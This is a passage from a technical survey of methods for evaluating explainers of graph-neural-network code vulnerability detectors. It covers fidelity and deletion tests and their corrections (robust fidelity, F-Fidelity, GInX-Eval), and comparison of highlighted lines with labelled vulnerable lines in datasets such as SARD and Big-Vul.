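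$$IS_g = 1 - (p_G - p_g).$$

This is Cheng and colleagues' version of Fidelity−, calculated for a single path. The system returns the highest-scoring path. Atashin and colleagues describe it as the path whose probability is closest to that of the whole graph, but the system would choose a path with a higher probability than the whole graph over one that matches it exactly. In `store`, the paths to lines 4 and 5 would both score 1, and the developer would see only one overflow.

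An explainer that selects its output by a keep-only test has an advantage when it is scored by one. Atashin and colleagues sensibly judge VulPathFinder instead by whether its paths contain the labelled lines.

### Effect on the detector and relevance to the flaw

A high Fidelity+ is evidence that the highlighted nodes affect the detector, provided that random nodes have much less effect, but not that the highlighted nodes are related to the flaw. If a detector flags `duplicate` only because of the variable name `rc`, highlighting the harmless declaration of `rc` gives a perfect Fidelity+ of 1 and a perfect Fidelity− of 0. Highlighting lines 3 and 4, where the overflow is, gives the worst possible scores, a Fidelity+ of 0 and a Fidelity− of 1.

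*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) therefore uses the two scores only to compare explainers under the same deletion procedure, not to measure whether an explanation is semantically correct.

Nodes whose deletion affects a detector's prediction can also be relevant to the flaw. BGNN4VD correctly flagged a flaw in the chat server OpenFire that lets an outsider make the server request an address of their choice. Ganz and colleagues took the top 10% of nodes from SmoothGrad, the explainer with the best descriptive accuracy on that detector. These nodes form a path from the function that receives the request, through the call that reads the address and the call that fetches an image from it, to an `if` statement where one would expect a check. A security expert could follow the flaw from this path, but this is a single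 example.

Ganz and colleagues found that many explainers concentrated on unimportant nodes and edges even when their descriptive accuracy was high. They suggest that the detectors had learned accidental features of the datasets. When Cheng and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to IVDetect, its fidelity on SARD was between 74% and 92%, but it found between 7% and 64% of the triggering lines.

Cheng and colleagues also tested directly whether a detector's verdict changes only when the flaw is altered. For each correctly flagged function, they altered 100 random sets of one to three nodes or tokens. Across seven detectors, 43% to 90% of the sets that reversed the verdict contained nothing from a triggering or fixing line. They conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explainers in vulnerability detection.

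This conclusion holds if the purpose is to locate flaws. But an explainer meant to show what a detector relies on should highlight harmless lines that reverse its verdict. The shares are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the random sets missed the flaw. If one node in ten lies on a labelled line, about 80% of such sets would miss those lines by chance. A share of 90% would then mean that changes to the flaw were no more likely than other changes to reverse the verdict, while a share of 43% would mean that they were several times more likely.

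## Why deletion tests can mislead, and proposed corrections

A detector's score can fall after a deletion because the deleted code was evidence for the verdict, or because the damaged graph is unlike any in the training data. Fidelity+ combines the two effects. ReVeal began to flag safe functions as vulnerable after Ganz and colleagues deleted some of the functions' nodes, probably because the damaged graphs were unlike its training data.

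*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) isolated the effect of damage to the graph by using a deliberately wrong explainer. Each artificial graph in the test contains either a small grid or a house shape, which determines its class. The wrong explainer ranks all the other edges first. Deleting its top-ranked edges leaves the grid or house intact, so accuracy should not change, but it fell.

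The keep-only test has the same problem. Amara and colleagues used a dataset of molecules in which the fragments that make a molecule toxic are known from chemistry. When they gave the network only these fragments, its internal vectors for the fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. A keep-only test would count these correct explanations as failures.

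### What counts as removal

Ganz and colleagues delete nodes, Cheng and colleagues set node features to zero, and Chu and colleagues delete edges. A researcher could also delete a statement from the source code and parse the remaining code into a new graph. These four procedures can give very different results for the same detector.

Without the declaration on line 2, the control-dependence graph of `store` has one edge connecting the function's entry node to the `if` and two more connecting the `if` to the calls on lines 4 and 5. Suppose each node has a single feature, which is 1 if the statement uses a pointer and 0 for the entry node. One layer replaces each node's value with the average of that value and its neighbours' values, and the readout adds up the results. The intact function scores 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 = 3.25.

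| Removal method | Fall in score for the `if` | Fall in score for the call on line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Delete the node's edges | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Delete the node | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Delete the code and parse again | 1.58 | 1.08 |

Setting the `if` node's feature to zero leaves the node in its neighbours' averages, where it pulls both calls down to 0.5. Removing its edges instead stops it from affecting the calls, but its own value of 1 still reaches the readout. Deleting the node removes that value too. Deleting the condition from the source code, keeping its body and parsing again makes both calls depend directly on the function's entry, which adds two edges to the graph. For the call on line 4, deleting the code and parsing again gives the same graph as deleting the node, because no other node depends on that call. Zeroing features makes the `if` look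 more than twice as important as the call, while deleting nodes makes them nearly equal.

Only parsing the code again after a deletion guarantees a graph that comes from source code, but the deletion can change what is wrong with the program. Without the condition, `store` can pass a null pointer to `strcpy`. This adds a flaw, so an accurate detector's score should rise. Deleting a declaration can leave code that doesn't compile.

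Even "delete the edges" has two meanings. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets the message along it to zero. After structural deletion, a network that averages over neighbours divides by a smaller number. After message suppression, it divides by the same number as before. If $U$ is the set of removed edges, $\psi_u$ the message from node $u$ and $c_{uv}$ the weight that the network gives this message at node $v$, the results at $v$ after the first layer differ by

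$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_u$$

for a network that adds up weighted messages. The whole difference comes from the edges that remain. In the example above, deleting the three edges of the `if` lowers the score by 0.25, but suppressing their messages lowers it by 2.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two procedures are equivalent if the network adds up messages with weights that don't depend on the other edges. The gated network in ReVeal sums its neighbours' vectors, so the choice of procedure should not matter there. It can matter for graph convolutional networks that divide by the number of neighbours, a common type that includes IVDetect and DeepWuKong.

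Amara and colleagues found that a similar choice, whether to delete edges or set their weights to zero, changed their rankings of explainers. They ranked the explainers by how well the explanations preserved the prediction, and the top three differed on five of six datasets.

### Explainers that optimise the test

In a deletion test, researchers judge an explainer using scores from the same detector it analysed. Some circularity is unavoidable, since faithfulness means how well an explanation fits that particular detector. It becomes a problem when the explainer optimises the same quantity that the test measures.

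An extreme case is an explainer that tries every set of eight edges and returns the one whose deletion lowers the score most. No other explainer limited to eight edges could get a higher Fidelity+, whatever the detector. If the detector gave low scores to disconnected graphs, this explainer would find the edges that hold the function's graph together. It would correctly identify the deletion that changes the score most, but would poorly explain why the detector flagged the intact function. CFExplainer and SubgraphX have a milder form of this advantage in removal tests, and explainers that preserve the prediction have it in keep-only tests.

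Di Mauro and colleagues measured the advantage directly. They built two rankings of edges with integrated gradients, one that reduces edges structurally and one that reduces only their messages, and tested each ranking with both kinds of removal. Let $F_{SM}$ be the result for the structural ranking under message suppression, and so on for the other combinations. Each result is the area under the curve of the fall in score as the share of deleted edges grows from 0 to 50%. If each ranking does better under its own kind of removal, both of these differences are positive:

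$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}$$

The experiment used 40 trained models for each combination of nine datasets and three network types. In 11 combinations, theory allowed the two kinds of removal to differ and the networks were accurate enough to test. Both differences were clearly positive in nine of these. In nine other combinations, where the networks add up messages, the two kinds of removal gave the same result to within rounding error, as expected from the proof.

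One of the two exceptions was an artificial task about the distance between two shapes, where the message-based ranking won under both kinds of removal. Winning under both is stronger evidence for a ranking than winning under only one.

The effect was weaker for GNNExplainer. Each of its two versions did better under its own kind of removal in only four of the 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, implements GNNExplainer with message suppression, so a researcher who uses that version and then deletes edges structurally is mixing the two procedures. In seven of the 11 combinations, the same GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under the two kinds of removal.

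Some of the verdicts also changed with the choice of output, when Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis of integrated gradients with the predicted probability and with the margin over the other classes. They recommend reporting the kind of removal, the output, the target class and the unit deleted, and testing with both kinds of removal when the research question doesn't determine which to use. This makes hidden choices visible, but either kind of removal can still produce off-distribution graphs.

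### Deleting only part of the explanation

One way to limit the damage is to delete less. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* deletes a random part of the explanation and averages over many draws. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. For a highlighted set $S$ in graph $G$, robust fidelity is

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G - E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big]$$

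$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S))\big].$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these are the ordinary Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph is unchanged and every explanation scores 0. The experiments use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so one test deletes about a tenth of the highlighted edges and the other deletes about a tenth of the unhighlighted edges.

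To check Fidelity+, the researchers took graphs with a known pattern and made the correct explanation worse in steps by removing some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between Fidelity+ and the number of wrong edges. A good measure gives −1, because its score should fall as errors increase.

| Dataset | Network | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|
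| Trees with added cycles | GCN | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| Trees with added grids | GCN | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Random graphs with a motif | GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| Molecules | GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| Trees with added cycles | GIN | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Trees with added grids | GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random graphs with a motif | GIN | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| Molecules | GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust fidelity ranks the explanations almost perfectly in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, both measures rank them in exactly the wrong order. The paper suggests that the network in that case (GIN, which adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours) generalised poorly on the dataset. If so, the network may not have used the pattern that the researchers planted. The experiment treats that pattern as the correct explanation, so it can't distinguish a bad measure from a network that relies on something else.

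Partial deletion can distinguish a complete explanation from an incomplete one for the toy `duplicate` detector, which needs `malloc`, `strcpy` and the edge between them. Ordinary Fidelity+ is 1 whether an explanation contains all three elements or only `malloc`. Deleting each highlighted element with probability 0.1 lowers the detector's output by an average of 0.27 for the full set and 0.10 for `malloc` alone.

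It works badly for `store`, where either overflow is enough for the verdict. If lines 4 and 5 are both in the explanation, the score falls only when both disappear, which happens in 1% of draws. With the 50 draws used in the experiments, there is a 60% chance that the score never falls, and a correct explanation would then score the same as an irrelevant one. Even without redundant evidence, an explanation of eight edges would stay intact in 43% of draws.

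Like ordinary fidelity, robust fidelity gives higher scores to larger explanations. The paper acknowledges this and compares only explanations with the same share of added edges.

### Training on damaged inputs

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose another correction in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that damaged inputs are familiar to it, and use the copy for the deletion test. They argue that robust fidelity is not enough, because some models become unreliable after even small deletions, and deleting a tenth of a large explanation can still remove a lot.

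The fine-tuning removes up to a share $\beta$ of each input's $n$ elements. The test must then stay within the same limit. If $s$ elements are in the explanation and $\alpha_0$ is the share that the researcher would like to delete, the shares actually deleted inside and outside the explanation are

$$\alpha^+ = \min\!\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\!\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\right).$$

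With the default settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the limit would be 113 edges in a median ReVeal graph, which has 1,132. For an explanation of eight edges, the test would delete either four of those eight or 113 of the other 1,124 at a time.

Fine-tuning made a large difference for images. Blanking a random 10% of pixels reduced one classifier's accuracy from 73% to 42%, but the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. A text classifier lost less than three percentage points without fine-tuning, and ordinary fidelity worked about as well as F-Fidelity for text. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring accuracy on randomly masked inputs, and using ordinary fidelity if accuracy drops little. This check would take little compute for a vulnerability detector.

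Zheng and colleagues compared the measures by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods and checking whether the scores fell. Ideally, the correlation between noise and score would be −1. For GradCAM on one image dataset, it was 0.81 with Fidelity+, so noisier explanations mostly scored higher. It was 0.20 with robust fidelity and −0.60 with F-Fidelity. For a variant of SmoothGrad on the same dataset, both corrected measures reached −1. The comparison assumes that the original explanations were good. Adding noise would not necessarily worsen an explanation that already highlighted the wrong pixels.

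F-Fidelity does no better than robust fidelity when the evidence is redundant. For `store`, it would delete exactly one of the two highlighted calls in every draw, so the toy detector's score would never change.

The more serious objection is that the fine-tuned copy is a different model from the one explained. Zheng and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ made the copy more accurate on damaged images but reduced its agreement with the original model. They consider 0.1 a reasonable compromise, and GradCAM's explanations of the two models looked similar. This similarity on images is weak evidence for code, where a detector may have learned a shortcut that fine-tuning weakens. For example, if half of all damaged copies lacked the suspicious variable name `rc`, fine-tuning could teach the detector to use other evidence.

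### Retraining after deletion

GInX-Eval takes this approach further by training on graphs from which the explanation itself is missing. It builds on ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues developed for image networks. Amara and colleagues rank the edges of every graph with an explainer, delete the top share $t$ from both the training and the test graphs, fine-tune the network on the new training graphs and measure its accuracy on the new test graphs:

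$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t)$$

They repeat this for shares from 10% upwards. A high score means that the network couldn't recover without the deleted edges, so those edges must have contained information that the rest of the graph lacks. A further score shows whether the explainer put the most informative edges first, by giving more weight to early rises:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big]$$

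The method passes the test that uses a deliberately wrong explainer. After fine-tuning, deleting irrelevant edges no longer reduced accuracy on the grid-and-house graphs, but deleting the correct edges reduced it sharply.

The results for real explainers contradict those of ordinary deletion tests. Integrated gradients, GradCAM, PGExplainer and masking one element at a time all removed less information than random deletion, and GNNExplainer removed about as much. In the keep-only test on the same datasets, the gradient methods did better than GNNExplainer.

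However, random deletion also did about as well as the correct explanation on every dataset but one. Amara and colleagues attribute this partly to correlations between edges, since randomly deleting a few informative edges can be enough to break the pattern. Matching random deletion is therefore only weak evidence against GNNExplainer, but there is stronger evidence against the methods that did worse than random.

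Retraining can also give misleading results about the original detector. Suppose a detector flags `duplicate` because of the variable name `rc`, and an explainer correctly highlights the declaration of `rc`. After retraining without such declarations, the network may learn to recognise the overflow instead. If so, its accuracy would not fall, and GInX-Eval would give a faithful explanation a low score. The method measures whether the deleted edges contain information that a network needs for the task, which may differ from the information the original network used.

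Zheng and colleagues also object that the pattern of deletions in ROAR can reveal the class, a problem that applies to GInX-Eval too. If an explainer removed the edges around `strcpy` only in vulnerable functions, the retrained network could learn that an isolated `strcpy` means "vulnerable" and remain accurate. F-Fidelity avoids this by using random masks, which don't depend on the explainer.

Retraining is also slow. Evaluating two explainers of an image network took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 with F-Fidelity, and the gap grows with each additional explainer because F-Fidelity fine-tunes only once. Amara and colleagues propose GInX-Eval as an occasional check rather than a routine measure.

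### Explanations that help a new model generalise

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, from February 2026, tests explanations without deletion. It trains new networks with guidance from an explainer and evaluates them on graphs that differ from the training data. The reasoning is that whatever causes the label should remain predictive when other properties of the graphs change, so a network that focuses on it should generalise better than one that relies on accidental features.

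The guidance is an extra term in the training loss. Let $a_v$ be 1 if the explainer considers node $v$ irrelevant and 0 otherwise. For an example with labels $y_c$ and predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_v \Big(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\Big)^2.$$

This pushes the gradients at irrelevant nodes towards zero, so that small changes to those nodes have little effect on the prediction. The graphs themselves stay intact. The explainer's score is the relative improvement over an ordinary network on unfamiliar data:

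$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

An increase in balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 would give a score of 10%. The study trained and evaluated 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. It divided each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the other three.

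For code, a researcher could train on short functions and test on long ones, or train on FFmpeg and test on QEMU. An explainer that pointed to actual overflows should then score better than one that pointed to project-specific variable names. But if the original detector relied on those names, an explainer would score worse for correctly identifying them. The method therefore tests whether explanations match the vulnerability more than whether they are faithful to the detector. Its central assumption is also harder to justify for a missing bounds check, because no node contains the cause.

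### Gradient scores against random deletion

None of the corrections removes the need for a comparison with chance. The May 2026 benchmark *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* makes this comparison for gradient scores of edges. It combines the two fidelity measures for the highest-scoring edges into a harmonic mean,

$$\text{char} = \frac{2\,\text{Fid}^+\,(1-\text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1-\text{Fid}^-)}.$$

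The score is this value minus the value for the same number of random edges, with the difference multiplied by 100. Averaged over eight datasets, it was 31.3 for GFT and 24.3 for GIT, both pretrained graph models, and 27.2 for GraphSAGE, an older supervised network. The other five models scored 14.0 or less. Their gradients still beat random edges on average, but sometimes only slightly, such as by 1.2 for one model on one dataset.

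The graphs came from academic, shopping and web data, and none represented code. The benchmark used the models without fine-tuning them on damaged graphs. A low result may therefore mean that the gradients identified the wrong edges, or that the model responded erratically to any deletion. Comparing deletions of equal size controls for the number of edges removed but not for their role in the graph, since deleting ten edges that connect large parts of a graph does more harm than deleting ten at its margins.

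### What a sound test on code graphs would require

To test whether a detector relied on a particular statement, researchers should delete that statement from the source code and parse the program again. Every graph would then represent real code, and the result would not depend on how a particular network handles blank nodes or missing edges. Researchers would also have to record whether the deletion changed the program's security. If it introduced a new flaw, as deleting the condition in `store` does, an unchanged score would not show that the statement was irrelevant.

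Parsing the shortened program again doesn't make it typical of the training data, so the test also needs a baseline for how much the score falls when comparable code is deleted. A suitable baseline would delete statements of the same kind, with a similar length and number of dependencies, from elsewhere in the same function. If deleting the highlighted statements lowered the score by 0.5 and deleting the matched ones lowered it by 0.4, only the difference of 0.1 would be evidence for the explanation. Deleting random nodes is a poorer baseline in a syntax tree, because most nodes are small, whereas many explainers tend to select nodes that span whole blocks.

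To deal with redundant evidence, researchers should delete the highlighted statements one at a time and together, and also run the keep-only test. They should test only functions that the detector flagged, keep the deletions small, and choose each explainer's settings on a separate set of functions. At least one test should use a kind of removal that none of the explainers optimised for.

Fine-tuning is harder to adapt to code than to images. Blanking a tenth of the pixels rarely changes what an image shows, but deleting a single statement can remove a vulnerability. If a flaw depends on two statements and each is deleted independently with probability 0.1, then 19% of the damaged copies no longer contain the flaw but are still labeled "vulnerable". Protecting those two statements during fine-tuning would keep the labels correct, but the detector would then never see a function without them,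 and testing a good explanation produces such functions by deleting those statements. It may be better not to fine-tune the detector and to rely on the matched baseline.

Finally, the deletion test needs checking on a detector whose reasoning is at least partly known. The networks by Groß and colleagues could provide a rough check because their scores are exact sums of node contributions. A node's contribution doesn't equal the effect of deleting it, but a test that consistently ranked random nodes above the largest contributors would be suspect.

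The experiments behind these corrections used molecules, artificial graphs, social networks, images, sensor data and text, but no code graphs. None of the three groups, Ganz and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues, ran a test that meets these requirements. Cheng and colleagues came closest. They kept deletions small, tested only flagged functions and included a random baseline, but they blanked nodes in the graph instead of deleting code, and they did not match their random nodes to the highlighted ones.

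## Comparison with labelled lines

Deletion tests evaluate an explanation using the detector's own output. Researchers can instead compare the highlighted lines with lines that a dataset labels as part of the vulnerability. This measures how well the explanation matches the vulnerability, which matters most to a developer, and it doesn't require running the detector on graphs with parts deleted. However, reliable labels are hard to get.

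### How lines get their labels

In SARD, XML files mark the triggering lines, but nothing marks the fixing lines. Cheng and colleagues noticed that most flaws in SARD have a standard repair, so they wrote a program to label the fixing lines.

For Big-Vul, the labels come from patches. Hin, Kan and colleagues (2022), in *LineVD*, follow the convention of IVDetect and describe the procedure in detail:

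1. Remove all comments and discard functions whose patch changes only the layout.
2. Write out the function before and after the patch, with blank lines as placeholders so that the line numbers match.
3. Label every line that the patch deletes.
4. Build the dependence graph of the patched version and label every old line that a data or control dependence links to an added line.

A modified line counts as both a deletion and an addition. In one of Hin and colleagues' examples, a timer function in the Linux kernel converts a count to a smaller integer type before adding it to a total, which can overflow. The patch removes the conversion, a single word, from line 22. Line 22 therefore gets a label, and so do lines 3, 19 and 21, on which the new version of the line depends.

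Hin and colleagues word their rule the other way round, as covering lines that depend on the added code. The direction matters most when a repair only adds code. Suppose a programmer repairs `store` by inserting a check between lines 3 and 4:

```c
if (strlen(first) > 15 || strlen(last) > 15) return;
```

The check uses the parameters from line 1 and runs only if the condition on line 3 holds. Lines 4 and 5 now run only if both names are short enough. Labelling the lines that the check depends on gives lines 1 and 3, but the overflows are on lines 4 and 5, which are labelled only if the lines that depend on the check are included. Labelling in both directions gives four of the five lines that contain code, so any two of the five would include a labelled line.

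### Coverage, precision and top-k accuracy

Let $S$ be the highlighted set for a function and $V$ the set of labelled lines or nodes. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap V|}{|V|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap V|}{|S|}.$$

Coverage is the same as recall. Cheng and colleagues calculate it once with the triggering lines as $V$ and once with the fixing lines. Top-$k$ accuracy is more lenient. It is the share of functions for which at least one of the $k$ highest-ranked lines has a label. If the labelled lines of `store` are 4 and 5, the measures give:

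| Highlighted lines | Precision | Coverage | Correct by top-k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 to 6 | 0.33 | 1 | yes |

Cao and colleagues describe a function in the encryption library OpenSSL on which the measures give very different results. The function has three marked statements. Coca highlighted all three and two others, for a precision of 60% and a coverage of 100%. IVDetect found two of the three, and 71% of the statements it highlighted were false alarms. Top-$k$ accuracy would count both explanations as correct.

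### IVDetect: an explainer on a function-level detector

Li and colleagues trained IVDetect's detector on the ReVeal and Devign datasets, which label functions but not lines, and ran it on Big-Vul. They kept the vulnerable functions that the detector flagged and compared GNNExplainer with two other ways of scoring edges. These use either the weights of a graph attention network, which learns how much each neighbour should count, or the gradient of the loss with respect to each edge. The table shows top-$k$ accuracy.

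| Statements highlighted | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 43% | 54% |
| 5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% | 73% |

GNNExplainer has the best results throughout the table, but the table has no random baseline. It is also unclear how far these explanations depend on line labels. Li and colleagues write that they used the fixed statements as labels when training the interpretation model, but GNNExplainer, as they describe it, learns a separate mask for each function and does not use such labels. If the labels did influence the explanations, the results overstate what an explainer can find without them.

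### LineVD: training on line labels

LineVD, a system by Hin and colleagues, classifies each statement directly instead of using an explainer. CodeBERT, which was pretrained on six programming languages but not on C or C++, turns each statement into a vector and the whole function into another. Two graph attention layers then pass information between statements along the dependence graph. The same final layers classify each statement and the function as vulnerable (1) or safe (0). LineVD multiplies each statement's class by the function's, so no statement can count as vulnerable in a function classified as safe.

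LineVD's training loss contains a term for every statement, so the model can't lower it by classifying the function correctly based on the wrong lines, as a function-level detector can.

Hin and colleagues trained and tested on Big-Vul, which has about 10,000 vulnerable functions and 177,000 others. They balanced the two classes in the training data but kept the natural ratio in the test data, and averaged the results over ten runs. The only outside method they compared against was IVDetect, using their own version of it.

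| | IVDetect | LineVD |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 69.5% | 90.0% |
| Average rank of the first labelled line | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Recall over all lines | 14.0% | 53.3% |
| F1 over all lines | about 0.18 | 0.36 |

The top-5 accuracy for IVDetect is close to the original 67%, which suggests that the reproduction is sound. The average rank of 8.2 is much worse than the 3.5 in Li and colleagues' paper, but they excluded labelled statements that the explanation had missed from their average. The F1 value for IVDetect is based on Hin and colleagues' statement that LineVD roughly doubles it.

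LineVD is clearly better at finding labelled lines. It is also faster, taking less than a second per function where GNNExplainer can take over a minute. Line labels are only one of several differences between the systems, however, and Hin and colleagues' tests of partial versions show that another matters a great deal for F1:

| | Statement predictions only | With the function-level prediction |
|---|---|---|
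| No graph network | 0.129 | 0.296 |
| Graph attention | 0.150 | 0.360 |

Without the function-level prediction, LineVD scores slightly below IVDetect, even though it trains on line labels. Most lines in the test data belong to safe functions, so a good function-level classifier prevents many false alarms. That improves F1 without making the system better at choosing between the lines of a vulnerable function. Top-5 accuracy is the fairer way to compare that ability, but Hin and colleagues report it only for the complete system. CodeBERT probably also contributes to the complete system's lead over IVDetect, because IVDetect uses simpler word vectors.

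Cao and colleagues argue for explainers because they can work where line labels are missing, and large datasets with statement labels made by people are lacking. LineVD also loses some accuracy on unfamiliar projects. When Hin and colleagues left one project at a time out of training, F1 on that project was between 0.25 and 0.33.

VulPathFinder (2025) combines elements of both designs. It predicts statements directly but uses a detector's scores to choose among the paths that lead to them.

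### How much chance explains

Hin and colleagues break down LineVD's predictions by statement type, and their counts help estimate how often a random selection of lines would include a labelled one. The test data contains 7,215 labelled lines in roughly 1,000 vulnerable functions, or about seven per function. Vulnerable functions in Big-Vul have 95 lines on average. Five lines picked at random from a 95-line function with seven labelled lines would include at least one labelled line 32% of the time.

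GNNExplainer's 67% is well above that, but its top statement is correct 5% of the time, while a single random line would be correct 7% of the time. The estimate for random lines is rough because functions vary in length and many lines contain no statement.

The function's header is a better guess than a random line. The labelled lines include 656 headers, so a tool that always highlighted the header would be correct for about two thirds of the vulnerable functions. GNNExplainer needed five statements to do as well. Headers are probably labelled so often because an added statement outside any `if` or loop is control-dependent on the function's entry. In the kernel example, the changed line is inside an `if`, and the header has no label.

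The header is also the type of statement that LineVD recognises best. LineVD found 530 of the 656, with an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.33 for assignments and 0.09 for `goto` statements. Part of its 90% may therefore come from a line that doesn't help a developer locate the flaw. Any study that uses these labels should report results for headers separately or leave headers out.

### Coverage in five explainers and four detectors

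Cheng and colleagues compared coverage with a lower and an upper reference value. The lower value is the average coverage from random selection. If a graph has $n$ nodes, $k$ nodes chosen at random cover $k/n$ of the labelled ones on average, however many are labelled. An explainer that scores below this finds fewer labelled nodes than random selection would on average.

The upper reference value assumes that every highlighted node has a label:

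$$\text{maximum coverage} = \frac{\min(k, |V|)}{|V|}$$

The SARD program that copies 99 bytes out of a 50-byte buffer has twelve statements, one triggering line and three fixing lines. In a graph with one node per statement, seven nodes chosen at random would cover 58% of either kind of line on average. A single node could cover the triggering line but at most one of the three fixing lines.

Despite its high fidelity on SARD, GNNExplainer applied to IVDetect covered at most 64% of the triggering lines and between 18% and 66% of the fixing lines. In a program of twelve statements, a seven-node explanation that covered 64% of the triggering lines would be barely better than chance.

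On triggering lines, four of the five explainers did worse than random selection in most cases. The exception was GradCAM, whose best result was about 80%, on DeepWuKong; it scored lower on ReVeal. DeepWuKong builds its slices around statements that could trigger a vulnerability, so these statements may be unusually well connected in its graphs.

Explainers should do better on fixing lines, because those lines distinguish a vulnerable program from its repaired version. On SARD, DeepLIFT had the highest coverage for three of the detectors, but stayed below 70% even with seven nodes. GNN-LRP reached 82% on IVDetect and did much worse on the other detectors.

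Results on Big-Vul were poorer. All five explainers fell clearly below random selection on the ReVeal and Devign detectors. The best explainers for the other two detectors, DeepLIFT on DeepWuKong and GNNExplainer on IVDetect, reached less than half of the maximum possible coverage. GNNExplainer beat random selection on IVDetect by only one to four percentage points. Li and colleagues reported a top-5 accuracy of 67% for the same explainer, detector and dataset, so an explainer can have a respectable top-5 accuracy and still do little better than random selection.

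More detailed figures are available for two of the detectors on a smaller sample from SARD. It covers poor input validation and memory access outside a buffer, and includes only functions whose repair leaves the number of lines unchanged. With seven nodes, the coverage was:

| Explainer | ReVeal, triggering | ReVeal, fixing | IVDetect, triggering | IVDetect, fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 75% | 73% | 14% | 70% |
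| GNN-LRP | 64% | 73% | 51% | 90% |
| GradCAM | 61% | 40% | 71% | 85% |
| PGExplainer | 73% | 65% | 56% | 72% |
| GNNExplainer | 56% | 57% | 68% | 69% |

On IVDetect, every explainer covered a larger share of the fixing lines than of the triggering lines, though for GNNExplainer the difference was slight. DeepLIFT had the largest gap, covering only 14% of the triggering lines despite having the highest Fidelity+ in the same sample (0.93). If IVDetect's predictions depend on the fixing lines, a faithful explanation should cover more of them. The pattern does not hold on ReVeal, where GradCAM and PGExplainer covered more of the triggering lines.

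Cheng and colleagues conclude that coverage has little to do with fidelity, but the two measures don't always rank explainers differently. DeepLIFT has the highest Fidelity+ on ReVeal in this sample, and no other explainer covers more of either kind of line. The rankings differ more clearly on IVDetect, where GNN-LRP and GradCAM both cover more fixing lines than DeepLIFT despite lower fidelity.

Coverage was also poor for TokenLSTM, a detector that reads code as a sequence of tokens rather than as a graph. Its best explainer was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. With seven tokens, SHAP covered 23% of the tokens on fixing lines in SARD, compared with 11% for random selection and a maximum of 85%. On Big-Vul, SHAP covered 9%, compared with 5% for random selection and a maximum of 30%. Unlike most graph explainers, SHAP stayed above chance on both datasets.

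### Errors in the labels

Some of the poor results may be due to wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues cite an audit by Croft and others that found label error rates between 20% and 71% in datasets from real projects. In Big-Vul, the errors arose mainly because the vulnerable statements were hard to trace from the patches.

Researchers disagree about which labels are more reliable. Cao and colleagues chose D2A for evaluating Coca because it marks the statements that lead to each flaw, which they consider better evidence than differences between code versions. Cheng and colleagues rejected D2A. Its labels come from warnings by the code analysis tool Infer, which were filtered by comparing successive versions of the code to remove false ones. According to the audit, more than two thirds of the samples still have inaccurate labels. If that share also applies to the functions Cao and colleagues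 used, Coca's overlap with the marked statements may largely measure agreement with Infer. Cao and colleagues used only functions that a detector had flagged, but this does little to exclude wrong labels if the detector makes the same mistakes as Infer.

Patches can also contain changes unrelated to the flaw. Suppose a patch corrects the length on line 3 of `duplicate` and also renames `out` to `copy`. It then changes lines 2 to 5, and all four get labels, so almost any explanation would have high precision. Label errors can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and they don't affect all explainers equally. An explainer that tends to mark variable declarations would benefit from this patch, while one that marks only line 3 would lose coverage.

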